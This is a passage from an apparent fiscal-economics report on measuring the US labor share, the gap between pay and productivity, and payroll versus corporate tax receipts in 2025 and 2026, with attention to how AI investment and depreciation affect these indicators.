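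The finding shows how a tax change can be mistaken for automation, but it is already dated. The BLS labor share fell by a further 0.9 points in the two quarters after Prakken's data end. Corporate profits rose over the same period by $590 billion at an annual rate, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is nearly 2 percent of GDI. The profit figure excludes depreciation and production taxes, so neither can account for the rise.

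The labor share also depends on how accountants treat spending on software and research. Suppose a company sells 100 of goods and pays its workers 60, of which 10 goes to programmers writing software for the company's own use. If accountants treat the software as a running cost, value added is 100 and the labor share is 60 percent. If they treat it as an investment, the software also counts as output, so value added is 110 and the labor share is 54.5 percent, although nobody's pay has changed.

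US statisticians began counting software spending as investment rather than as a business expense in 1999, did the same for research in 2013, and revised the earlier figures to match. This change raises measured capital income but not wages, so the measured labor share falls as companies spend more on software and research. In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng find that the change accounts for the entire decline in the US labor share.

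AI companies will add to this effect because a large part of what they pay engineers to develop models counts as investment, so the labor share can fall even while these companies are hiring. The latest international standard for national accounts also treats data as an asset, so countries' measured labor shares will drop again when they adopt it.

The BLS measure divides pay, which comes from income records, by output, which comes from production and spending data. The income and output sides of the national accounts should agree but never quite do, and a change in the gap between them, or a revision to either side, moves the BLS share even if nothing has changed for workers. The GDI measure avoids this problem by taking both numbers from the income side.

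Ireland's GDP jumped in 2015 when multinationals moved patents and other intellectual property there. The jump distorts Ireland's labor share as well as its tax ratio, and the transfers also raised depreciation. Irish statisticians now publish a modified national income that removes much of this depreciation, and an Irish labor share is hardly usable without that adjustment.

### How much of the long decline is left

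*Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the most recent attempt to separate measurement effects from real economic change. Abhay Duggirala, an economist at Goldman Sachs, attributes about 40 percent, or 3 points, of the roughly 7.5-point fall in the BLS share since the 1990s to relabeled owners' income, faster depreciation and uncounted stock pay. Duggirala considers the other 4.5 points a real shift, caused mostly by higher markups, automation and workers' weaker bargaining power.

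Rognlie reaches a more skeptical result in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) by subtracting depreciation and looking at housing separately from the rest of the economy. Capital's share of net income in the rich countries fell until the 1970s and then rose by a similar amount. The overall increase since 1948 came entirely from housing.

A fiscal indicator should also treat housing separately, because about 3.6 of the 17 cents that go to profit, interest and rent are rent that homeowners are counted as paying themselves. Nobody receives this rent in cash, and the US government doesn't tax it.

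DiSalvo and York's figures show the same rise and fall. Compensation made up roughly 69 percent of net income just after the Second World War and 75 percent in the 1970s, and it has since fallen to 68.3 percent. Whether labor's share has declined therefore depends on the starting year. It has fallen nearly 7 points since the 1970s but changed little since just after the war.

| Adjustment | Period | What is left of labor's decline |
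|---|---|---|
| Correct the pay of the self-employed (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin) | Up to 2012 | About two thirds |
| Count relabeled owners' income as pay (Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick) | Since the 1986 tax reform | About two thirds |
| Treat software and research as running costs (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng) | Postwar | None |
| Subtract depreciation and set housing aside (Rognlie) | 1948 to the early 2010s | None since 1948, but a clear fall since the 1970s |
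| Subtract production taxes (Haver Analytics) | 2000 to early 2026 | 8 points up to 2022, none afterward |
| Adjust for owners' income, depreciation and stock pay (Goldman Sachs) | Since the 1990s | 60 percent, or 4.5 points |

These corrections cannot be added together, because the high-earning partners who distort the BLS estimate for the self-employed are often the same kind of professionals who relabel their pay in corporations, and because the studies cover different sectors and years. Goldman's 40 percent is lower than the sum of the separate estimates, partly because it leaves out Koh and colleagues' adjustment.

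Koh and colleagues' result is the only one that would remove the decline in labor's share entirely, and it is a weak reason to dismiss the decline. Their arithmetic is right, but software earns money for its owners for years after the programmers were last paid. Treating it as a running cost would hide a kind of income that AI may greatly increase. The result is more useful as a warning that the measured share depends on an accounting convention, so a change of convention can look like a change in the economy.

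A shift of output toward industries that employ few people could also lower the overall share without any change inside companies. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, tests this across fourteen sectors and finds that the fall in the payroll share between 2019 and 2024 came entirely from within industries. The payroll share counts wages but not benefits. The same was true of the declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

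*Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis 2024) documents a falling labor share in other countries and in various industries, which an American tax reform cannot explain. This is the strongest reason to think some of the US decline is real. Goldman's estimate of 4.5 points falls between the skeptical and alarmed ones and is a sensible central figure. Over about 30 years, that is 0.15 points a year.

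### How AI hardware separates the gross and net shares

The gross labor share includes depreciation in its denominator, and the net share leaves it out. If d is depreciation as a share of income, then:

gross share = net share × (1 − d)

With the net share at about 60 percent, each one-point rise in depreciation's share of GDI lowers the gross share by about 0.6 points, even if workers and owners divide the rest as before. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* shows depreciation rising from 10 percent of GDI in 1929 to nearly 17 percent now, enough to lower the gross share by about 4 points.

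AI could speed this up, because the computers in a data center wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while an office building lasts for decades. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI's growth, divides US spending on AI data centers into computers, networking equipment and construction, and only the construction is long-lived. If companies buy $300 billion of AI computers every year and each computer lasts five years, depreciation on them starts at $60 billion a year and reaches $300 billion in the fifth year, or 0.9 percent of today's GDI. The gross share then falls by more than half a point, about a fifth of the 3-point threshold, without any worker losing income.

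Recent data center spending has had little visible effect on total depreciation so far. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Consumption of fixed capital* shows depreciation in US businesses rising from $2.49 trillion in 2021 to $3.30 trillion in 2025. The fastest growth, 11 percent, came in 2022, when inflation was high. Growth slowed to 5.5 percent in 2024 and picked up only slightly, to 6.0 percent, in 2025. But depreciation lags purchases, so most of the effect is still to come.

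The invented economy that produces 1,000 a year shows why the distinction matters to a treasury. Suppose 160 of its 400 in capital income goes to replacing worn-out equipment. The state taxes labor income at 30 percent and profit after depreciation at 25 percent, which raises the same 240 as before. Output then grows by 50. In one case, 40 of the 50 covers the cost of short-lived computers, and in the other, all of it is profit.

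| Case | Output | Labor income | Depreciation | Profit after depreciation | Gross labor share, percent | Net labor share, percent | Receipts | Receipts, percent of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 600 | 160 | 240 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 240.0 | 24.0 |
| Short-lived computers | 1,050 | 600 | 200 | 250 | 57.1 | 70.6 | 242.5 | 23.1 |
| Higher profits | 1,050 | 600 | 160 | 290 | 57.1 | 67.4 | 252.5 | 24.0 |

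The gross labor share falls by 2.9 points whether the new income is profit or covers depreciation, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases. The net share falls five times as far when the new income is profit. Receipts relative to output hold steady in that case, but drop when the new income covers depreciation, which companies deduct from taxable profit. The simple formula for lost revenue, which applies an average tax rate to all capital income, would predict 23.6 percent in both cases. An analyst who sees the gross share fall should therefore find out what replaced labor income before estimating the lost revenue.

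The net share has its own weakness, because statisticians can't observe depreciation directly and estimate it from assumed rates of wear for each type of asset. If AI chips become obsolete faster than those rates imply, official figures will understate depreciation and overstate profit, making the net labor share look too low.

### Which measure to use for a budget

Compensation as a share of GDI is the best main measure for fiscal purposes. It covers every employee, including the government and nonprofit workers whom BLS leaves out and who pay the same taxes. It needs no estimate of what the self-employed would have paid themselves, and its numerator is close to the income on which employers withhold taxes. The quarterly figures also arrive quickly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis published GDI for the third quarter of 2026 on November 25, eight weeks after the quarter ended. The BLS share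 is useful mainly because it is widely quoted, and an analyst should be ready to explain why the two differ.

The cross-check should be compensation as a share of GDI net of depreciation and production taxes, which was about 66 percent in the second quarter. It removes the effects of tariffs and short-lived hardware, the two most likely sources of a false alarm in the next few years. Corporate tax should stay in the denominator because it comes out of owners' income. If depreciation and production taxes have not changed, a 3-point fall in the main measure corresponds to a fall of about 4 points in the cross-check. If the main measure falls by 3 points and the cross-check barely moves, receipts may slip relative to output, but the division of income between workers and owners has not changed much.

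Measured from 2021, the main measure has already failed the test, having fallen by 3.4 points by the third quarter of 2026. But 2021 was an unusual year because the economy was still recovering from the pandemic, and the fall from 2022 is 2.1 points. Prakken's series, which resembles the cross-check but keeps depreciation, showed no fall from late 2022 to early 2026, so until then there was a good case that this was a false alarm. Profits have risen since the spring, which weakens that case. If the cross-check also falls by 4 points, tariffs and hardware will no longer be an adequate explanation.

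## Measuring the gap between pay and output

Economists and journalists often describe the shift of income away from workers using the pay-output gap, the difference between growth in output per hour and growth in hourly compensation after inflation. The gap and the labor share are calculated from almost the same data, and their overlap can be derived algebraically, so a widening gap adds little independent evidence that the labor share is falling.

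### Why the gap and the labor share overlap

Total compensation is hourly compensation (W) times hours worked (H), and the value of output is its price (P) times its quantity (Y), so:

labor share = (W × H) ÷ (P × Y)

Hourly compensation divided by output per hour, W ÷ (Y ÷ H), gives unit labor costs, so the formula simplifies:

labor share = unit labor costs ÷ price of output

Suppose a baker earns $30 an hour and makes 10 cakes an hour, and the bakery sells each cake for $5 more than its ingredients cost. The labor cost is $3 a cake, and the labor share is 60 percent. A better oven lets the baker make 12 cakes an hour for the same pay. The labor cost falls to $2.50 a cake and the labor share to 50 percent. If competition cuts the price to $4.17 above the cost of ingredients, the labor share returns to 60 percent, and workers benefit from cheaper cakes instead of higher wages.

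For small changes, growth rates can simply be added and subtracted:

percent change in labor share = hourly pay growth − productivity growth − output price growth

The pay-output gap combines the same pay and productivity figures with a different price index:

pay-output gap = productivity growth − (hourly pay growth − consumer price growth)

Combining the two equations gives:

pay-output gap = percent fall in labor share + (consumer price growth − output price growth)

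The gap therefore adds only a comparison of two price indexes to what the labor share already shows. BLS adjusts pay using a consumer price index, which covers what households buy, including imports and housing. The output price index covers what American businesses produce, including exports and machinery.

Over long periods the two indexes can diverge widely. In the November release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 21.9 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in 2017, while real hourly compensation was 10.8 percent higher. Consumer prices rose about 37 percent over that period and output prices about 33 percent. The faster rise in consumer prices explains about a third of the gap between output and compensation, and the lower labor share explains the rest.

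The difference between consumer and output prices still matters to a budget because Social Security benefits follow consumer prices. When consumer prices rise faster than output prices, benefits grow relative to the economy, even if the labor share holds steady.

### What happened in 2026

Nonfarm business output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026 while hours worked did not change, so output per hour also rose 4.9 percent, according to revised figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on December 8. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the productivity surge could explain why employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month.

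| Nonfarm businesses, percent change | Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | Over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Hourly compensation | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Unit labor costs | −2.0 | 1.8 |
| Output prices (estimate) | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Labor share (estimate) | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| Consumer prices | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Real hourly compensation | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Pay-output gap | 3.9 | 1.7 |

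Some rows differ by a tenth from the sums above because of rounding and compounding. The output prices are estimates that start from the November release, which showed a 4.1 percent rise over the year. Later that month the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter growth by 0.9 points in real terms but only 0.6 points in current dollars, which implies slightly slower price growth.

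A single quarter's change in unit labor costs is weak evidence, and revisions can even reverse its sign. The fall that drew the most attention was in the third quarter of 2025, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated at 1.9 percent, but the revised figure was a 0.1 percent rise. Over four quarters, unit labor costs rose by 1.8 percent, and the labor share fell because output prices rose more than twice as fast.

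The labor share fell by about 1.2 percentage points, from 53.9 to 52.7 percent. Higher hourly pay alone would have raised it by 2.2 points, but productivity growth lowered it by 1.3 points and higher output prices lowered it by 2.1.

Prices therefore account for much of the decline. If output prices had risen by 2.4 percent, as they did in 2025, and nothing else had changed, the labor share would have fallen by only about 0.3 points. Output prices jumped in the spring, rising at an annual rate of 7.0 percent. August figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2026) show consumer prices rising at a rate of 5.3 percent that quarter, or 3.6 percent without food and energy. GDP prices rose faster than the prices of what Americans bought, so export prices must have outpaced import prices. A jump in energy prices would have this effect in a country that exports a lot of oil and gas.

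The same jump explains why the pay-output gap, at 1.7 percent, was smaller than the 2.2 percent fall in the labor share. Since 2017, consumer prices have risen faster than output prices, which widened the gap, but over the latest year output prices rose faster and narrowed it. The gap alone therefore understates that year's shift in income away from labor.

Pay could still catch up. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, expects productivity gains to allow higher wages in the long run, though she warns that businesses could keep the gains as profit. Hourly pay rose by 4.2 percent over the past year. If productivity kept growing by 2.4 percent a year and output prices slowed to their 2025 pace, the formula implies that hourly pay would have to rise by about 7 percent in a year to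 bring the labor share back to 53.9 percent.

The gap also varies between industries. In manufacturing, real hourly pay rose by 1.7 percent over the year while output per hour fell by 0.1 percent. BLS measures factory output differently, so the comparison with other businesses is rough, but the recent widening does not seem to come from factories.

### Where the money went in corporations

The accounts of nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, show what replaced labor income. BLS divides the price of a unit of their output into labor costs, profit, and other costs, mainly depreciation, interest, and production taxes.

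Output that these companies sold for $1.00 in 2017 cost about $1.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.33 a year later. The BLS indexes imply that about 3.4 cents of that year's 4.8-cent increase went to profit, 0.8 cents to other costs and 0.6 cents to labor.

Other costs per unit rose by 6.7 percent in 2025, while unit profits fell by 0.8 percent. That fits the argument that tariffs and depreciation, rather than higher profits, were lowering the labor share. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, however, other costs rose by only 2.2 percent and unit profits by 15.9 percent.

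Unit profits rose 18.7 percent in the third quarter while unit labor costs fell 0.8 percent, but profit is a smaller part of the price than labor costs, so the two changes are closer in size when measured in cents. FRED's *Profit per unit of real gross value added of nonfinancial corporate business* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, shows profit of 22.4 cents per unit in the third quarter of 2025. Profit rose about 4 cents per unit over the following year, while labor costs fell a little over half a cent.

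Hourly pay rose by about 4.2 percent both in nonfinancial corporations and in nonfarm businesses as a whole, but productivity grew by 5.0 percent in the corporations and 2.4 percent in the wider group. Nonfinancial corporations produce about two thirds of nonfarm business output, so for both productivity figures to be right, output per hour would have to have fallen by roughly 3 percent in the rest, mainly finance and unincorporated businesses. That is hard to believe in a year of solid growth. Some of the corporate surge may be measurement error, and an analyst should wait for further revisions before relying on its size.

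### Why it matters whose pay falls

The labor share and the pay-output gap both use total or average pay. Tax revenue also depends on how that pay is distributed, because the income tax takes a larger share of high pay and the Social Security tax applies only to pay below a yearly ceiling.

US income tax rates for 2026 range from 10 to 37 percent, with a standard deduction of $16,100 for a single person (IRS, 2025). Payroll taxes still total 15.3 percent of wages below the Social Security ceiling, which is $184,500 (Social Security Administration, *2026 Social Security Changes*). Above that ceiling, only the 2.9 percent Medicare tax applies, plus 0.9 percent on a single worker's wages over $200,000.

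Consider a single office worker who earns $70,000 and a single engineer who earns $400,000. Neither has other income or claims tax credits.

| Federal tax on wages, 2026 | Office worker, $70,000 | Engineer, $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | $6,570 | $103,134 |
| Social Security tax | $8,680 | $22,878 |
| Medicare tax | $2,030 | $13,400 |
| Total | $17,280 | $139,412 |
| Percent of wages | 24.7 | 34.9 |

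Forty of these office workers together earn $2.8 million, the same as seven of the engineers. If AI replaced the office workers, the treasury would lose about $691,000 a year in taxes on their wages. If it replaced the engineers, the loss would be about $976,000, or 41 percent more. The labor share would fall by the same amount in both cases. Spending on unemployment benefits would partly offset the difference, since 40 people might claim them instead of seven.

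Pay cuts affect tax revenue differently from job losses because a cut removes the part of a salary taxed at the worker's highest income tax rate. The table shows how much the treasury loses when a single worker's wages fall by $10,000. The last column assumes that the lost pay becomes profit taxed at 15 percent.

| Wages before the cut | Income tax lost | Payroll taxes lost | Total loss, percent of lost pay | Loss after tax on profit, percent |
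|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | $1,550 | $1,530 | 30.8 | 15.8 |
| $150,000 | $2,400 | $1,530 | 39.3 | 24.3 |
| $200,000 | $2,400 | $290 | 26.9 | 11.9 |
| $400,000 | $3,500 | $380 | 38.8 | 23.8 |

Of the four pay levels, a pay cut costs the treasury most at $150,000, where the worker is still below the Social Security ceiling but already pays 24 percent income tax on the last dollar. The loss is smallest at $200,000, where the income tax rate is the same but the cut affects only wages above the ceiling.

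Because of these differences, the budget effect of a fall in the labor share depends on whose pay is lost. If all the lost pay came from workers like the one earning $150,000, a fall of about 2 points would cost the budget half a percent of output. If it came from workers earning $200,000, the same loss would take a fall of about 4 points. The 3-point threshold is reasonable for a broad mix of workers, but an analyst should lower it if the losses are concentrated among well-paid professionals below the ceiling.

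The ceiling on earnings subject to Social Security tax will rise to $192,300 in 2027, while the tax rates stay the same (Blake, 2026, *Social Security change will see workers pay $484 more in 2027*). The program's wage-indexed limits follow the national average wage, which was $69,846.57 in 2024, according to the Society of Actuaries' *Social Security Changes for 2026*.

That average is a mean, or total wages divided by the number of workers. Half of workers earn more than the median and half earn less. Very high salaries raise the mean but barely affect the median, and pay in shares at AI firms can have the same effect. The mean can also rise when nobody gets a raise. If a firm employs two clerks at $25 an hour and an engineer at $100, the mean is $50. If software replaces one clerk, the mean rises to $62.50.

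The mean can also stay the same while the median falls sharply. Suppose five single workers each earn $70,000, then four of them drop to $40,000 while the fifth rises to $190,000. Total pay, the mean and the labor share do not change, but median pay falls by 43 percent. At 2026 rates, federal taxes on their wages rise from $86,400 to about $97,700, because the top earner's extra pay is taxed at higher income tax rates.

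Tax credits could reverse that gain. An extra $2,800 in credits for each of the four low-paid workers would cancel it, and the earned income tax credit, which supplements the pay of low-income working families, reaches $8,231 for those with three or more children. Falling median pay can therefore raise or lower revenue, depending on who loses pay and what support they receive.

An analyst should track median pay and the share of wages above the Social Security ceiling alongside the labor share. Falling median pay would show that ordinary workers were losing ground even if the labor share held steady, and a growing share of wages above the ceiling would be a sign that payroll tax revenue was lagging behind total pay. Either measure would arrive too late to replace a faster indicator if it relied on employers' annual wage reports. The Society of Actuaries notes that the Social Security Administration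 needs several months to process these reports and correct errors, so the average wage for 2024 was still the latest available in October 2025.

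## Reading payroll, income and corporate tax receipts

Tax receipts are the fastest fiscal data available. American employers withhold income and payroll taxes from each paycheck, and large employers send the money to the Treasury within days. The Treasury reports it on the next business day, long before the Social Security Administration has processed the year's wage reports. But receipts depend on tax law as well as income, and in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the most obvious reading of them pointed in the wrong direction.

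### From daily statements to annual tables

| Source | When it appears | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Treasury Statement | Next business day | Withheld taxes in one line, corporate taxes in another |
| CBO's monthly review | Around the 8th to 10th of the next month | Income, payroll, corporate and customs receipts, and withheld taxes as one series |
| Monthly Treasury Statement | Usually a few days after CBO's review | Income, payroll, corporate and customs receipts |
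| OECD revenue tables | Each November or December, for the year before | Types of tax, for all levels of government |
| European Commission tax tables | Yearly, more than a year late | Taxes on labor, capital and consumption |

CBO adds up the daily statements to estimate the latest month's total before the Treasury publishes its own. The estimates are usually close. Rainey (2026) reported in *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* on November 9 that CBO estimated October's revenue was $36 billion lower than a year earlier. Three days later, the Treasury reported a drop of $35 billion.

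The European Commission's tables come closest to directly measuring a shift in the revenue mix. The Commission assigns every tax to labor, capital or consumption, and national finance ministries use tax returns to split the personal income tax among wages, pensions, self-employment and investment. The Commission divides the revenue from each group by the income or spending taxed to get an effective tax rate. It counts taxes on pensions as taxes on labor, so the labor total can rise as a country ages, and it counts taxes on self-employment income as taxes on capital. The tables are published too late to give early warning, so they are best used to check, a year or two afterward, whether the faster series were right.

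### The ratio of payroll to corporate taxes

The simplest test for a shift from labor to capital is the ratio of payroll to corporate tax receipts. If income moved from workers to companies, the ratio should fall, because payroll taxes should grow more slowly than corporate taxes. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) for May compares the first eight months of fiscal 2026 with the same months a year earlier.

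| October to May, billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 1,823 | 1,910 | 5 |
| Payroll taxes | 1,166 | 1,227 | 5 |
| Corporate income taxes | 298 | 210 | −30 |
| Customs duties | 81 | 189 | 132 |
| Total, including other receipts | 3,482 | 3,655 | 5 |
| Payroll taxes divided by corporate taxes | 3.9 | 5.8 | 49 |

The ratio rose by half, which made the government look much more reliant on workers, even though the labor share was falling to record lows and corporate profits rose sharply from the spring onward.

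Corporate tax receipts did not rise with corporate income, mainly because of the 2025 reconciliation act, the tax and spending law that Congress passed that July. The act let companies take larger deductions for certain investments. CBO notes that receipts would otherwise have been expected to rise.

As a simplified example of such a deduction, a company earns 100 a year before equipment costs and spends 50 a year on servers that last five years. Under the old rule, it deducts a fifth of each purchase every year, which comes to 10 for each of the last five purchases, or 50 in all. The law then changes to let it deduct the full price of new servers immediately while it finishes writing off the old ones.

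| | Before the change | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction for new servers | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Deduction for older servers | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Taxable profit | 50 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Tax at 21 percent | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 10.5 |

The company's tax falls by 80 percent in the first year and returns to its old level by the fifth, though its sales, profits and payroll never changed. The real swing is smaller because the old rules already allowed companies to deduct part of the cost at once. Even so, corporate receipts should recover as the old deductions run out, and the ratio of payroll to corporate taxes should fall. An analyst who took 2026 as the starting point could then mistake the recovery for a shift from labor to capital.

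The recovery will come later if companies keep increasing their investment, as AI companies have. Faler (2026) reports in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* that spending on chips, data centers and power supplies qualifies for the break, though Congress did not design it for the AI boom. Groz (2026) finds in *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year*, an article in a left-leaning magazine, that companies tied to the data center build-out received nearly half of all corporate tax breaks in 2025.

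AI investment has therefore pushed the ratio toward labor. If AI also reduces the pay of the workers it replaces, the government could lose revenue from labor before it gains any from capital. Total receipts relative to output would then be a better guide than the mix of taxes, as long as the analyst corrects them for the change in law.

### The full year and October 2026

The ratio also depends on which months it covers. Most companies pay estimated corporate tax in April, June, September and December, and refunds can offset much of what the Treasury collects in other months. *US Books Bigger September Surplus, Fiscal Gap Narrows* (Taborda, 2025) reports that the Treasury collected $134 billion in payroll taxes and $62 billion in corporate taxes in September 2025, a ratio of 2.2. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) for July reports $139 billion and $14 billion, a ratio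 of 9.9.

Small revisions matter in months when corporate receipts are low. CBO first estimated that corporate receipts fell by 73 percent from May 2025 to May 2026. A few days later, Bloomberg News' *US refunds $22 billion tariffs, offsetting customs revenue* (2026) put the fall at 67 percent, using Treasury data.

Adding up the latest twelve months removes the seasonal pattern. An analyst can calculate the sum from published totals:

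12-month sum = last full fiscal year + this year to date − same months of last year

For payroll taxes in the year to May 2026, the formula gives 1,748 + 1,227 − 1,166, or $1,809 billion. The next table applies it to figures from CBO's reviews and, for July, to changes reported in the *Debt and Deficit Lack of Progress Report* (2026) from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank.

| Period ending | Payroll taxes, 12 months, $ billion | Corporate taxes, 12 months, $ billion | 12-month ratio | Ratio for the fiscal year to date |
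|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,748 | 452 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| November 2025 | 1,759 | 452 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| December 2025 | 1,765 | 424 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| January 2026 | 1,771 | 430 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| April 2026 | 1,801 | 394 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| May 2026 | 1,809 | 364 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | 1,790 | 358 | 5.0 | about 5.2 |

The year-to-date ratio jumps to 12 in November because companies make no large quarterly payment in October or November. The 12-month ratio rises more steadily, from 3.9 to 5.0. If payroll and corporate receipts in August and September matched those of a year earlier, the ratio for all of fiscal 2026 was also about 5.0. If corporate receipts in those two months had been 25% higher, it would have been 4.8.

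Total receipts for fiscal 2026 were $5.40 trillion, up 3 percent, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The rise came largely from individual income and payroll taxes, according to CBO's review as reported in Pringle's *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (2026). Pringle also puts the deficit at 6.2 percent of GDP, up from 5.8 percent. Together these figures imply that receipts fell from about 17.1 to 16.8 percent of GDP.

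Tax law changed, so that decline is not a revenue shortfall in the sense defined earlier. The government cut taxes on companies and households, and it had to refund $145 billion in tariffs after the Supreme Court struck down many tariffs in February 2026. Tariff receipts net of those refunds fell by $22 billion over the year.

October 2026, the latest month available, looks worse. Lawder (2026), in *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit*, reports that receipts fell 9 percent from a year earlier, to $369 billion. Customs receipts fell by $12 billion. Income tax that people pay directly, rather than through an employer, fell by $29 billion because October 2025 included late payments from Californians whose filing deadlines the government extended after wildfires. All other receipts, which are mostly withheld taxes, rose by about $6 billion, or 2 percent, although October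 2026 had one fewer weekday. The October figures therefore show no sign of a collapse in taxes on pay.

### Labels, deadlines and capital gains

Employers send withheld income tax and payroll tax to the Treasury in a single payment, and the Treasury cannot tell the two apart when the money arrives. It divides them using advance estimates and corrects the division later, when it has tax returns and other information. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) for the full fiscal year records that the Treasury moved $34 billion of past receipts from income tax to payroll tax in 2024 and $4 billion the other way in 2025.

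Those corrections distorted the growth of both taxes in fiscal 2025.

| Growth from fiscal 2024 to 2025, percent | As recorded | Without the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld income tax | 9 | about 7 |
| Payroll taxes | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Withheld taxes as one series | 6 | 6 |

Wages rose by 5 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Because the Treasury had reclassified old payments, an analyst who saw only the recorded payroll figure might have wrongly concluded that payroll taxes were falling behind wages. The single series for withheld taxes, which CBO published a month earlier, avoids this problem because the correction moves money only within that series.

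Something similar seems to have happened in June 2026. According to the American Action Forum, payroll taxes were $62 billion higher than a year earlier after eight months of the fiscal year, but only $34 billion higher after nine. Taken at face value, these figures imply that payroll receipts in June were $28 billion lower than in June 2025, a drop of roughly a fifth. The year-over-year gain in income tax grew by $47 billion in the same month. Job losses would have reduced both taxes, so a reclassification of receipts between them is the likelier explanation. Withheld taxes as a whole were still 4 percent above the previous year, according to Thomson Reuters' *CBO estimates FY 2026 budget deficit hits $1.4 trillion* (2026).

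Postponed tax deadlines cause a different error, because they move actual payments from one year to another. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lets taxpayers in disaster areas pay late. It postponed some 2023 deadlines until early in fiscal 2024, and CBO estimates that this shifted $35 billion of corporate tax and $35 billion of individual tax into that year.

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
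|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate taxes as recorded, $ billion | 420 | 530 | 452 |
| Corporate taxes with late payments moved back to 2023, $ billion | 455 | 495 | 452 |
| Payroll taxes, $ billion | 1,614 | 1,709 | 1,748 |
| Ratio as recorded | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Ratio with late payments moved back | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The recorded ratio fell by a sixth in 2024, which would worry anyone watching for a shift to capital. Counting the late payments in the year they were originally due removes almost all of that fall. The same adjustment reduces the 2025 fall in corporate receipts from 15 to 9 percent.

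An indicator that counts all individual income tax as a tax on labor can move in the wrong direction. When share prices rise and investors sell, tax on their capital gains increases income tax receipts, and the government appears to depend more on workers. An AI boom could have this effect even while income was moving from workers to shareholders. In fiscal 2025, income tax payments that employers did not withhold rose by $105 billion, or 11 percent. These payments include tax on investment and business income, so an analyst should not count them with wage taxes. Withheld taxes also include more than tax on ordinary wages, since employers withhold tax when workers receive shares as pay.

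IRS and Treasury revenue totals differ because the IRS counts what it collects before paying refunds and excludes customs duties, while the Treasury subtracts refunds and includes customs duties. Newsroom America's *IRS Reports Record $5.6 Trillion in FY 2026 Collections, Faster Refunds* (2026) gives a total of $5.6 trillion and growth of nearly 5 percent, compared with the Treasury's $5.40 trillion and 3 percent.

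Refunds were unusually large in 2026. Midway through 2025, the reconciliation act cut taxes on income earned that year, but employers kept withholding at the old rates, so households got the excess back as refunds the following spring. The IRS reports that refunds rose by more than 20 percent, while CBO shows an increase of 11 percent through May. Much of the gap between these figures probably comes from tax credits paid to people who owe less tax than the credit is worth, since CBO counts some of those payments as spending.

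Tariffs can also hide changes in the mix of revenue. Income and payroll taxes made up 85.8 percent of federal receipts in the first eight months of both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. Excluding customs duties, their share rose from 87.9 to 90.5 percent. The rise in tariffs had fully offset the increase in their share caused by the fall in corporate tax.

A change in federal law can affect state budgets because many states base their corporate tax on federal rules. Miller (2025) reports in *COGFA* that the Illinois legislature's forecasting commission thought the federal act was undermining the state's corporate tax forecast. An analyst who used state receipts as independent confirmation of the federal trend would be counting the effect of the same law twice.

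### Repairing the series

An analyst can correct most of these problems in four steps:

1. Treat withheld taxes as one series, so that Treasury relabeling has no effect.
2. Use 12-month sums, and move postponed payments back to the period in which taxpayers originally owed them.
3. Remove the effects of changes in tax law, using official cost estimates.
4. Divide each tax by its tax base, to separate changes in income from changes in effective tax rates.

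The first two steps are mechanical. They matter even for withheld taxes, which are steadier than corporate taxes but still jump from month to month. The differences between CBO's cumulative totals show that withheld taxes were 9 percent higher in December 2025 than a year earlier, 2 percent lower in January 2026 and 12 percent higher in May. Employers deposit the money shortly after payday, so a payday near the end of a month can move a large sum into the next one. Over the eight months to May, withheld taxes were 4 percent higher than in the same period a year earlier.

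Removing changes in law is harder. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, publishes a figure for each provision and year. The analyst adds the estimated loss back to receipts to approximate what the old law would have raised. For corporate taxes in the eight months to May 2026, the size of that correction decides the answer:

| Assumed growth of corporate receipts under the old law, percent | Corporate receipts, October to May, $ billion | Payroll taxes divided by corporate taxes |
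|---|---|---|
| As collected (−30) | 210 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 298 | 4.1 |
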